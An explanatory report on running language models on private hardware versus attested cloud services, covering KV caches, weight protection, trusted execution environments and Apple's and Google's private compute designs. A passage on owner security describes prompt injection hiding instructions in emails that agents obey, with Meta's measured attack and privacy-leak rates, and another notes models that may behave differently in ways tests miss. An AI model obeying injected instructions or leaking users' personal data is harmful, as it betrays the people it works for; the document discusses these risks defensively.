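# Running large language models on private hardware: feasibility, verifiable privacy and the protection of weights

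## What running a model involves, and what there is to protect

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, a fragment at a time. What it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer obtains by training the model on very large amounts of text. Running a finished model to get an answer is called inference, and most of it takes place in data centres owned by the developer or a cloud company. But anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it, and several developers now publish weights for anyone to download. People run these models on laptops, on desktop machines with a good graphics processor (GPU), and on a few linked machines in an office.

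Moving inference out of the data centre changes who can read the user's text and who can copy the weights. Both changes are easiest to see by following a single prompt, first through an ordinary cloud service and then on a laptop.

### One prompt in the cloud

Suppose a patient pastes a hospital letter into a chat service and asks what it means. The patient's device encrypts the text and sends it to the operator's servers, which decrypt it, so the encryption protects the text only in transit. Software then splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token may be a short word or part of a longer one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives an average of four tokens for every three words.

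The model is a stack of layers, and each layer applies its own share of the weights to the output of the layer below. Inference begins with prefill, in which the whole prompt goes through the layers together. Every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a "key" and a "value", which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These lists make up the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far. In the next phase, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token goes through all the layers, using the cache and adding its own entries to it. Prefill mostly keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that decode is limited mostly by memory, because each step rereads the weights and the cache but does fairly little computation with them.

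The cache is bigger than one might guess. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units in a layer that each keep their own keys and values), D the count of numbers per head, S the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up equal space. For a model of 70 billion weights with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, that makes 320 KiB for each token, and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel. For privacy the cache matters because it is a by-product of the user's text, and operators like to keep it for a while so that a follow-up question does not have to start from nothing.

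The operator largely decides how long to keep users' data. According to its developer documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it or where the company sees a need to prevent harm. Encrypted keys and values may stay on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Approved business customers can have Zero Data Retention. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep none of these customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, except images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material. People who use ChatGPT privately get less protection. Authorised staff and contractors may read their chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI's consumer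 help page advises users not to enter anything sensitive that they would not want reviewed.

A court can also override an operator's deletion policy. In 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with Zero Data Retention, because it had not stored their data.

The operator's access to the text does not imply bad faith, because the computation needs the text unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, explains that inference requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights, and that homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data without decrypting it) is not yet practical at this scale. The text and the weights are therefore both unencrypted on a processor during inference,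 and their confidentiality depends largely on who owns that processor and who can see the data on it.

### The same prompt on a laptop

To run a model on a laptop, the owner downloads the weights once and loads them into memory, and the laptop does the tokenising, prefill and decode itself. The obstacle is fitting the weights in memory. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, often four, which reduces the memory they need to about a quarter but loses some accuracy.

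Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describes running models of about 30 billion weights, at four bits each, on a 32 GB Apple laptop that was also meant for everyday work with a browser and editor open. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, in this case about 3 billion (the active parameters). This saves computation, but the other 27 billion must still be in memory. Jain repeatedly had to choose between a more capable model and enough free memory for the KV cache, and the laptop spent much of the time swapping memory to disk.

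Long prompts make the user wait for the first token. In logs that Jain saved from debugging sessions, the median wait was about 69 seconds when the model had to process a prompt from scratch and under 3 seconds when most of it was already in the cache. Some of the logs don't identify the machine.

In return, the hospital letter, the cache and the answer can stay on a machine that the patient owns, and no operator keeps a log. This holds only if the software around the model also keeps the data private. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for sharing inference among institutions, lists ways a locally hosted model can still depend on outsiders, including log-in services, model downloads and the collection of usage data. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) makes the more basic objection that local inference determines where the computation happens but not which uses of the information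 are justified. For example, an assistant built into the operating system might never contact a server but still keep notes that its owner does not want it to keep.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

"Distributed inference" can mean splitting one model across several machines, usually because it does not fit on one. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a different run of the model's layers, and the machines work in turn. In tensor parallelism, the machines split every layer and work at the same time, which requires far more traffic between them. A November 2026 guide on NVIDIA's *DGX Station* page shows how to run GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on two desktop workstations, since the largest models no longer fit on one. Jain ran a model across two laptops over Wi-Fi; chat felt usable, but coding sessions were too slow to be worthwhile. In the Petals network, volunteers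 with consumer GPUs each hosted some of the layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Petals ran at about one step per second, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

The same phrase can describe a change in ownership, in which inference that used to run in a few companies' data centres now runs on the machines of many private owners, each running a whole model. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, compare this to the move from mainframes to personal computers. They estimate that models with at most 20 billion active parameters could handle 88.7% of a large sample of single-question requests if each request went to the best model for it, although no single local model came close to that figure. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, treats the same development as a gap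 in oversight, because controls on commercial providers do not reach a model on a private computer.

"Distributed" can mean that one model is split across several machines, such as two workstations with the same owner, or that models run on machines with many owners, such as a thousand people's laptops. Petals is distributed in both senses, which complicates privacy because strangers' machines receive intermediate results computed from someone else's prompt. Petals and several similar systems were designed for speed and shared capacity, and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* notes that none of them treats privacy as a primary goal.

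### Public weights and secret ones

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A recent example is Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends for local work where privacy matters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest systems. Which models are open can change. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The gap in ability between open and closed models is not large. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at four months on average between January and May 2026.

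As RAND observes, guarding particular copies of weights that are already public has no value. Someone who steals a laptop with Muse Glimmer on it gains the hardware, but no weights that weren't already available.

Closed weights need protection because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who stole the weights would need only inference hardware and the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights. They could then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

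Fine-tuned models fall in between, and they matter a good deal to small organisations. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own data. If a clinic fine-tunes a public model on its patients' letters, the resulting model is no longer public, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the organisation that adapted a model in this way as its owner. The clinic has reason to hide these weights because they took work to produce, and because models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and can repeat them.

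### Who threatens what

Three things are worth protecting. The first is the user's data, which includes the cache and logs as well as prompts and answers. The second is the secrecy of the weights, if they are not public. The third is the integrity of the weights and software, meaning that nobody has tampered with them. Integrity matters even for a public model, because an altered copy of the weights might give bad advice whenever a certain phrase comes up, and an altered program might send every prompt to a stranger.

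There are also three kinds of adversary. The first is a remote intruder, who breaks in over a network and may be anyone from an amateur to an intelligence service. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to this range. For the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation with on the order of a thousand experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The second is the service operator, which is the company that runs the model for others, together with its staff and any court that can give it orders. The third is the person who physically holds the machine, who may be a thief, a data-centre technician or a paying customer. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists similar adversaries and adds the chip's manufacturer and other customers on the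 same server.

Two hardware features are meant to protect against some of these people. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor built to hide code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. It encrypts what it writes to memory with keys that no outside software can access. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software the TEE is running. A user's device, or a developer about to release a decryption key, checks this statement before sending anything secret.

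The table shows the adversaries for each asset in the four proposed arrangements. An attested cloud service runs inference remotely inside TEEs, and the user's device checks the TEEs' software before sending data. A sealed deployment runs a closed model on the customer's premises in a form meant to stop the customer from reading the weights.

| Arrangement | User's data | Secrecy of weights | Integrity of weights and software |
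|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on one's own machine | Remote intruder; thief who takes the machine | Nobody, if the weights are public; intruder and thief, if the owner has fine-tuned them | Remote intruder, including one who doctors a download; anyone who gets at the machine |
| Attested cloud service | Service operator; remote intruder; anyone who can touch the servers | For a closed model: remote intruder; the hosting company and its technicians | Service operator; remote intruder; anyone who can touch the servers |
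| Sealed deployment | Remote intruder; the developer, if its software has a way to send data out | The customer, who holds the machine; remote intruder | The customer; remote intruder; the developer, through updates |
| Guarded data centre | Service operator; remote intruder | Remote intruder; insiders with physical access | Remote intruder; insiders |

When an open-weight model runs at home, the person who holds the machine is the one whose data needs protecting, but in a sealed deployment that person is the main potential attacker. In its design for sealed deployments, NVIDIA says that a cloud service protects the developer's model, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and TEEs protect both. TEEs do so only as long as the hardware withstands attacks by its holder, and ANSSI points out that chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs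 are supposed to resist.

### Four positions and what divides them

Advocates of running open-weight models locally argue that data is safest when it never leaves hardware the user controls, and that downloadable models are good enough for most of what people need. Advocates of attested cloud services, as in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, argue that users can have both larger models and privacy if outsiders can check what the servers run. Advocates of sealed deployment, such as NVIDIA in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, want developers to ship encrypted closed models to customers' own servers, so that neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. Others, including Thiergart and colleagues, want to keep the strongest models' weights in guarded data centres because they consider these models too valuable and too dangerous to keep anywhere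 a capable state could steal them.

One person could hold several of these views at once, and run a small model at home, send harder questions to an attested service, and still want the strongest weights behind thick walls. Some of the disagreement is about how to weigh one person's privacy against everyone's safety. Much of it, though, turns on matters of fact:

- How large a model can an affordable machine hold, and how quickly does it answer?
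- Does linking several machines give a usable larger model, or only a slow one?
- How far do the models that run at home fall short of the best closed ones on the work people want done?
- Can an owner establish that a local model and the software around it send nothing out?
- Can a TEE keep a secret from someone who has the machine on a workbench and plenty of time?
- How well can one person or a small office protect fine-tuned weights with ordinary means?
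- How much harm could a thief do with the strongest weights, given that open models reach similar ability some months later?

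## The case for open-weight models on one's own machines

Most advocates of local inference already run models on their own machines. They are largely programmers and technology writers, and few want to give up cloud models altogether. They argue that whoever holds both the machine and a copy of the weights controls who sees the data, which version of the model runs and how long it stays available.

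### What local users hope to gain

*Why and How to Run Local Models in Zed* (Zed, 2026), published by a company that makes a code editor, states the case plainly. Its author, a developer, still uses the strongest closed models when a task needs them, but for much other work prefers a model that runs on hardware the developer controls and "won't disappear because a provider changed their pricing or limits".

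Many cloud providers promise to keep no data, but customers of an ordinary cloud service have to trust the operator to follow its deletion policy. The software around a local model can still send data out, but the owner can inspect and block those connections. The Zed author therefore overstates the case in arguing that only local models give "absolute certainty" because the data never leaves the owner's network.

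The Zed author cares most about availability. Alex Cheema, who runs the local-inference company EXO Labs, said that businesses also want to be able to carry on if a provider withdraws a model or changes its terms. He was speaking on *State of the Union* (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026), a conference panel of people who build or promote local AI. A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner replaces it. A cloud provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model under the same name, and the Zed author lists protection against this as a benefit of owning the whole setup. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but its publisher can stop releasing successors. Meta did roughly that when it kept its new Muse Spark models closed after years of publishing its Llama models.

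Local models also work without an internet connection. Nader Khalil of NVIDIA recalled trying one on a phone during a flight in about 2023, when it took 20 minutes to finish a sentence. By April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could run a 2.5 GB version of Google's Gemma 4 on an iPhone and found it fast and useful.

Local inference saves money mainly for people who already own a capable computer, or who would otherwise pay metered prices for an agent that runs all day. Owners pay nothing per token, so their spending levels off after they buy the hardware. But Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, concedes that the price of a top machine would buy several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription, with better performance and money left over.

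Some advocates care less about privacy or cost than about being able to examine and modify the model. Buckenham argues that fine-tuning a local model puts its user on equal terms with the people who trained it, which is impossible while they control access. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes a similar case in *Pushing Local Models With Focus And Polish*, and is upset by the thought of "locking all the experimentation away from the average developer". He also admits that local models are still much harder to use than they should be.

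### Why agents strengthen the case

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it open files, run searches, send messages and use the results to decide what to do next. With a chatbot, users choose what to disclose. In the older way of coding with ChatGPT, as Khalil described it, users picked out snippets, pasted them in and copied the answer back. The code editor Cursor changed this by letting the agent look through the files and decide what it needed. This is convenient, but the agent now chooses what to disclose. If the model runs in the cloud, its operator receives the contents of any file the agent reads, including files the user would never have pasted.

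A personal assistant sees even more private data, because it works with mail, calendars and messages. A patient who once pasted a single hospital letter into a chatbot might now give an agent the whole mailbox. Much of this text comes from other people, who never agreed to share it with an AI company.

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. One reason it gave for building the model was that an agent that manages a schedule, drafts messages and organises files "needs deep access to personal context" (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta also wanted the model to work with or without an internet connection. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including for profit.

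*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta's researchers trained the model for this job. They invented people with jobs, habits and 10 to 14 contacts each, and filled simulated accounts with weeks of mail, calendar entries, documents and messages. The model practised tasks in these accounts. In one part of the training, the researchers penalised it for telling a third party more than the task required and rewarded it for sharing what was necessary. They also set a firm limit on the model's size so that it would run in 32 GB of graphics memory, which they regard as the practical ceiling for consumer hardware.

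Agents also change the economics. A chatbot runs only when someone prompts it, but the owner of a useful agent may want it to run all the time. The two assistants Viticci uses most now run entirely on a Mac Studio, with a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Meta's own behaviour complicates its argument. A month after releasing Muse Glimmer, it launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls this arrangement secure and private. Convenience is one likely reason Meta chose the cloud. Matthew Berman, another member of Khalil and colleagues' panel, thinks current local setups are too difficult for most people, including many enthusiasts.

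Many users also combine local and cloud models. Viticci sometimes uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct a group of local models, and Berman splits work between cloud and local models. In these setups, any information the cloud model needs to plan the work still leaves the machine.

### From LLaMA to Muse Glimmer

The movement began in early 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with researchers and someone leaked them within days. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running such models on ordinary computers. Tools with friendlier interfaces, such as Ollama and LM Studio, followed. *Muse Glimmer 30B* credits this ecosystem with the infrastructure that local models still rely on.

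For some time a home user had to choose between weak models and very slow ones. Meta's Llama 405B came closer to the closed models in 2024, but Cheema got only two tokens per second from it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model. Like its predecessor V3, R1 has a mixture-of-experts design, which Cheema credits with making very large models more practical on desktop machines. DeepSeek also used R1's written reasoning to train much smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

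OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. In *Running local models is good now*, the machine-learning engineer Vicki Boykis judges local models by how often their answers need checking against a cloud model, which Boykis calls a "personal vibe metric". gpt-oss was the first local model whose answers Boykis needed to check much less often.

In 2026 small models became usable as agents. Boykis found that Gemma 4 could do coding tasks on a four-year-old Mac at about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the best cloud models. Local models could not do such tasks at all six months earlier, but Boykis still doubts they are ready for production software. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.6-27B, a 56 GB download, beat the company's previous open flagship, an 807 GB download, on all the major coding benchmarks. Gerganov used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small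 mundane tasks". Zed reported that use of local models in its agent had tripled in ten weeks. Böckeler (2026), in *Viability of local models for coding*, had given up on local models after repeated disappointments but returned to them because so many people claimed they had improved.

Hardware makers now market to people who want to run models on their own machines. NVIDIA sells the small DGX Spark and the larger DGX Station for use at a desk, and Viticci recommends Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio specifically for local agents.

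Most of these reports come from enthusiasts, and some of the speakers sell local-AI products. The reports are good evidence that skilled people now choose local models for real work, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary office would experience.

### Dependence on Chinese models

Zed's author, Viticci and Gerganov all chose Qwen models, so a movement that values independence relies heavily on Alibaba, which develops them. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a report on American businesses' dependence on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their committees had spent seven months examining how companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, adopt these models.

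The chairmen concede that these models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading ones. They fear a repeat of Huawei, whose inexpensive equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that China's government promotes open weights deliberately to create lasting dependence, and that Chinese developers improved their models by harvesting the outputs of American ones. Models are also harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can adapt and rename them. Willison, for example, tried Ornith-1.0, a coding model that a little-known developer had built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The developer disclosed this, but others might not.

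Running a Chinese model on the user's own machine largely removes the most obvious worry, that it sends data to China. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces this risk. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models there, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts.

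However, running a model locally does not change behaviour that training has built into its weights. In an April letter to Airbnb that the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen repeated an earlier finding that state-backed Chinese models "covertly censor and manipulate information". Their November report adds that such models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Political censorship hardly matters to someone who wants a hospital letter explained, but a hidden flaw would matter much more in an agent that can read mail and run commands. A private owner has little chance of finding such a flaw.

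Relying on future releases is a smaller problem for an individual than for a company. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, whereas someone using Zed can download another model and select it from a menu. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would stop a copy already on someone's laptop from working.

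The chairmen also argue that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. This is only partly true of models small enough for a home machine, since Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer are all American. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Glimmer scored 75.5 on a test of tool use, against 62.5 for Qwen3.6-27B. It scored lower than the Qwen model at operating a desktop computer (65.9 to 75.6) and at working from the command line (51.7 to 60.7). Alibaba has since released Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison calls excellent. An owner can avoid Chinese models today, but with weaker results on some tasks.

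Politicians and companies disagree about how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen want a national programme for American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wants American models to lead but opposes restricting foreign ones because he thinks this would "centralize AI rather than putting more power in people's hands". Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* notes that Meta makes its money from advertising and can give models away, which puts pressure on rivals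 that sell access to theirs.

### The owner as security department

A cloud provider employs people to update its servers and watch for intruders. Someone who runs a model at home has to do that work themselves, and running an agent adds to it. Boykis runs every agent session inside a container, a restricted environment with its own files and programs. The agent gets a command line but no Python or web browser, and it cannot delete files elsewhere on the machine. An experienced engineer can set this up, but a family doctor probably would not think to do so.

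A carefully set up agent can still be deceived. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that the agent obeys them as if they came from its owner. In a test by Meta's researchers, these attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Qwen3.6.

The models were also tested on whether they revealed remembered personal information where it did not belong. Muse Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, about half of Qwen's 53.4%. Gemma's was 12.1%, but Gemma also passed on less of the information that the tasks required. An agent that runs entirely on local hardware can therefore still send personal information, such as a diagnosis, to the wrong person.

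Advocates can reply that cloud agents read the same hostile emails, so prompt injection is not a special weakness of local ones. The private files are often on the owner's computer already, and the owner has to protect them with or without a model. A break-in at one home exposes one household, while a break-in at a provider could expose millions of customers. But these arguments are stronger for a model that only answers questions than for an agent with permission to read everything and send messages. Ahmad Osman, also on Khalil's panel, is trying to reduce the burden with a package that installs and configures a complete local system for the user's hardware. Such a package would spare people many mistakes, but they would have to trust whoever maintains it.

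### What has to be true

To deliver what its advocates want, local inference first needs models that fit on affordable machines and are good enough for the work people would otherwise send to a cloud service. A clinic whose local model cannot handle difficult letters, for example, protects only the easy ones if its staff paste the rest into a cloud service.

The owner must also be able to check that the model and the software around it send nothing out without permission. This is easiest for a model that needs no network and much harder for an assistant that has to send email. The machine must also withstand the attackers its owner is likely to face, because the mailbox, the agent's memory and any fine-tuned weights may now all be on the same computer.

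## The case for a cloud service that proves what software it runs

People who need a larger model than their laptop can hold usually have to rent one in the cloud and trust the operator's privacy promises. Advocates of attested cloud services want users to be able to check those promises. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the best-known service of this kind in 2024, explains why ordinary promises are hard to verify and sometimes hard to keep. A software update can accidentally start logging prompts without any outsider noticing. Engineers who repair a broken server can often read everything on it, and so can criminals who steal their passwords.

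InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a practitioner who sorts cloud AI into three kinds by what the operator can do. In the first, the operator can read and keep everything. In the second, the operator promises zero data retention but still handles readable text. In the third, called "zero operator access", the operator should never be able to read the text.

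This kind of service requires little work from its users. The patient with the hospital letter would not need to buy a workstation or set up a container, because the phone does the checking. Attestation could also ease local users' worry that a provider might quietly substitute a cheaper model, since Apple's servers protect model files against tampering in the same way as programs. It would not stop a provider from raising its prices or withdrawing the model.

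### One request, step by step

Suppose the letter is too difficult for the model on the patient's phone, so the phone uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Most of the security work happens before the phone sends anything.

1. When a PCC server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. This process is called measured boot. Apple's servers also refuse to run any code that Apple has not signed.
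2. A security chip in the server signs the list of hashes with a private key that cannot leave the chip. The signed statement is the attestation, and it comes with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt data for that server.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the hashes with a public log of Apple's software releases. The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove one without leaving evidence. If the hashes match no entry, the phone sends nothing.
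4. The phone encrypts the letter so that only servers that have passed the check can read it. A simple design would encrypt it to one machine. Apple's phones encrypt it to a small group, any of which can answer. The equipment that directs traffic in the data centre has no key.
5. The encrypted letter travels through a relay that belongs to another company and hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use token shows that the phone may use the service without revealing whose phone it is.
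6. One server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also chooses new random encryption keys for its disk at every restart, so anything that software wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable.

The attestation has to cover the server's public key as well as its software. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about an open version of this design, explains that an attacker could otherwise forward a genuine attestation from an honest server, attach a different key and read everything the phone then encrypted.

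The relay and the token limit what an intruder could do after taking over one server. They prevent the intruder from steering a particular person's requests to that machine, so the intruder gets only a small, random share of everyone's traffic, and a broader attack is more likely to attract attention. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, found this idea interesting and new to machine learning.

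Whether a server deletes the data it has read depends entirely on its software. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that no cryptographic protocol can force this deletion. The server also has to delete the KV cache, because researchers have reconstructed prompts from cached keys and values. Attestation helps only indirectly, by identifying the software that someone must then inspect to check whether it deletes the data.

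### Apple's move into Google's data centres

At first Apple designed the chips, wrote the software, ran the data centres and certified the hardware. Users had to trust only one company, but *OpenPcc* objects that this company was also the operator the system was supposed to protect them from.

The early service also had a weak model. Dittmar and colleagues found a way to send their own questions to PCC and ran standard tests between December 2025 and March 2026. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview outscored Apple's model by 16.7% to 22.8%, depending on how they prompted it. This was a serious shortcoming, because access to a better model is the main reason to use the cloud.

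In June 2026 Apple announced new models built with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. The most demanding requests would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, while Apple's own servers stayed in use. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, thinks Apple needed Google's models and then had to find a way to run them without ruining its reputation for privacy. He may well be right, but Apple's motive doesn't affect whether the protections work.

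The move changed whom users have to trust, because Google now holds the machines. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) list the main parts: Intel processors with a TEE called TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with a similar feature, and Google's Titan chip, which checks that each machine starts correctly. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices accept only releases Apple has approved.

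A TEE normally treats the rest of the computer as hostile, so its users don't inspect the software there. Apple thought this was too risky, because that software might still pick up indirect clues about the protected data, such as timing. PCC's attestation therefore covers the surrounding software as well. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe an open-source version that the two companies developed for this purpose.

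Apple also stopped relying on a single chip maker's signature for any component that could leak user data if compromised. It now requires attestation from at least two independent companies' roots of trust, which are chips whose built-in keys start a chain of signatures. Someone who stole one company's signing key therefore could not pass off altered software as genuine. But the GPU has to work on the unencrypted prompt, and a second signature would not stop a faulty or malicious GPU from leaking it.

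Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet to guard against tampering before a machine goes into service. It had gone further in its own data centres, where it photographed components at high resolution, sealed each server with a tamper switch and had an outside observer monitor the process.

Not all of these protections were in place at launch, and Apple said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer. Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If PCC works as described, neither company has old prompts to hand over, and Google could not secretly install altered software because Apple's devices would reject it. An order to tamper with the hardware would be harder for users to detect.

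Agents may make the design harder to secure. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded additions to the contents page of Apple's PCC security guide, including an agent that keeps limited information between requests. The 2024 design kept nothing after each answer. The guide also describes servers that check other servers on the phone's behalf, so a mistake in the checking server's software could expose data to machines that the phone never checked itself.

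### Google's service and the open designs

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to let features on Pixel phones use larger Gemini models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes general-purpose servers with AMD's TEEs and a specially secured version of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. As with PCC, the servers keep data only as long as needed to handle a request, and a third-party relay hides the user's internet address.

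The main difference is who checks the attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, describes the process. The phone has a Google public key built in. Google's internal key store lets a server use the matching private key only after Borg Prime, the system that manages Google's computing jobs, has approved that server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the attestation properly.

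Google publishes hashes of the programs, but had not published the programs when the service launched. Outsiders can use the hashes to detect that Google has changed something, but not to learn what the software does. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the programs and the attestation evidence.

*OpenPcc* tries to remove the dependence on one company. Its prototype runs on hardware that anyone can buy, an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. An Intel service examines the evidence from both chips and signs the result, which the user's device checks. Anyone can rebuild the software from its published source code and confirm that the hashes match. A separate open-source project, OpenPCC from the start-up Confident Security, has similar aims. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents a third open design, TikTok's Private Verifiable Compute, which organisations can also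 run on their own premises.

| Service | Who makes the main chips | Who runs the servers | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple silicon | Apple | Apple | The programs and some of the source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Google, with Apple's PCC software | The programs, with open-source host software |
| Private AI Compute at launch | AMD and Google | Google | Hashes of the programs and an audit summary |
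| *OpenPcc* prototype | Intel and NVIDIA | Any organisation | All the source code |

The privacy protections in *OpenPcc* slow the model only slightly. The researchers ran Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the same machine with and without the protections, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. With the protections, the median wait for the first token rose by 6.73%, and the median speed of writing after that fell by 3.78%. The worst case was a single very short prompt, for which the first token took 28.9% longer. Attestation takes about two seconds, but the device can reuse the result for several minutes.

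These results don't quite test the case for attested services, because many laptops can run an 8-billion-weight model without the cloud. The tests also used only one GPU and prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. A model large enough to justify using the cloud may need many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and encrypting that traffic could add more overhead than these tests found.

A service that hides prompts from its operator also makes misuse harder to investigate. Google addresses this by running automatic filters inside the protected servers to check the model's responses against its policies. Some providers are instead moving toward retaining customer data. InfoQ reports that customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service must accept 30 days of data retention. Users may therefore find no attested service that offers the strongest closed models.

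### What attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a chip with a key certified by its manufacturer measured a particular set of programs. If the attestation covers the server's encryption key, as it should, it also proves that data encrypted with that key goes to the machine running those programs. It can also report some settings, such as whether debugging is switched off. These conclusions hold only if the chip reports accurately and nobody has stolen its key.

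Attestation does not prove that the programs are safe. An operator could publish a program that copies every prompt to a stranger, and the attestation would still identify it. Someone has to read the software to find such a problem, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software. A phone can therefore confirm that it is talking to a listed release before any outsider has examined that release.

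Apple's software is also harder to inspect than it could be. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that researchers cannot rebuild the finished programs from it. They have to work largely from machine code, where a deliberate back door would be easier to miss.

Attestation also cannot prove that the chip maker is honest. NVIDIA says that with its technology no one can look at users' data, "not even the system's builders". Anderson and colleagues disagree, arguing that whoever designs the hardware can always add a hidden way to send data out, whether they want this power or not. Even a chip from an honest maker may not withstand a physical attack.

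The protection also depends on the device's own rules. The *OpenPcc* client accepts an Intel processor whose status is "OutOfDate", meaning that it lacks the latest security fixes. This helps operators, who cannot update every machine at once, but a successful check therefore does not guarantee protection against known flaws.

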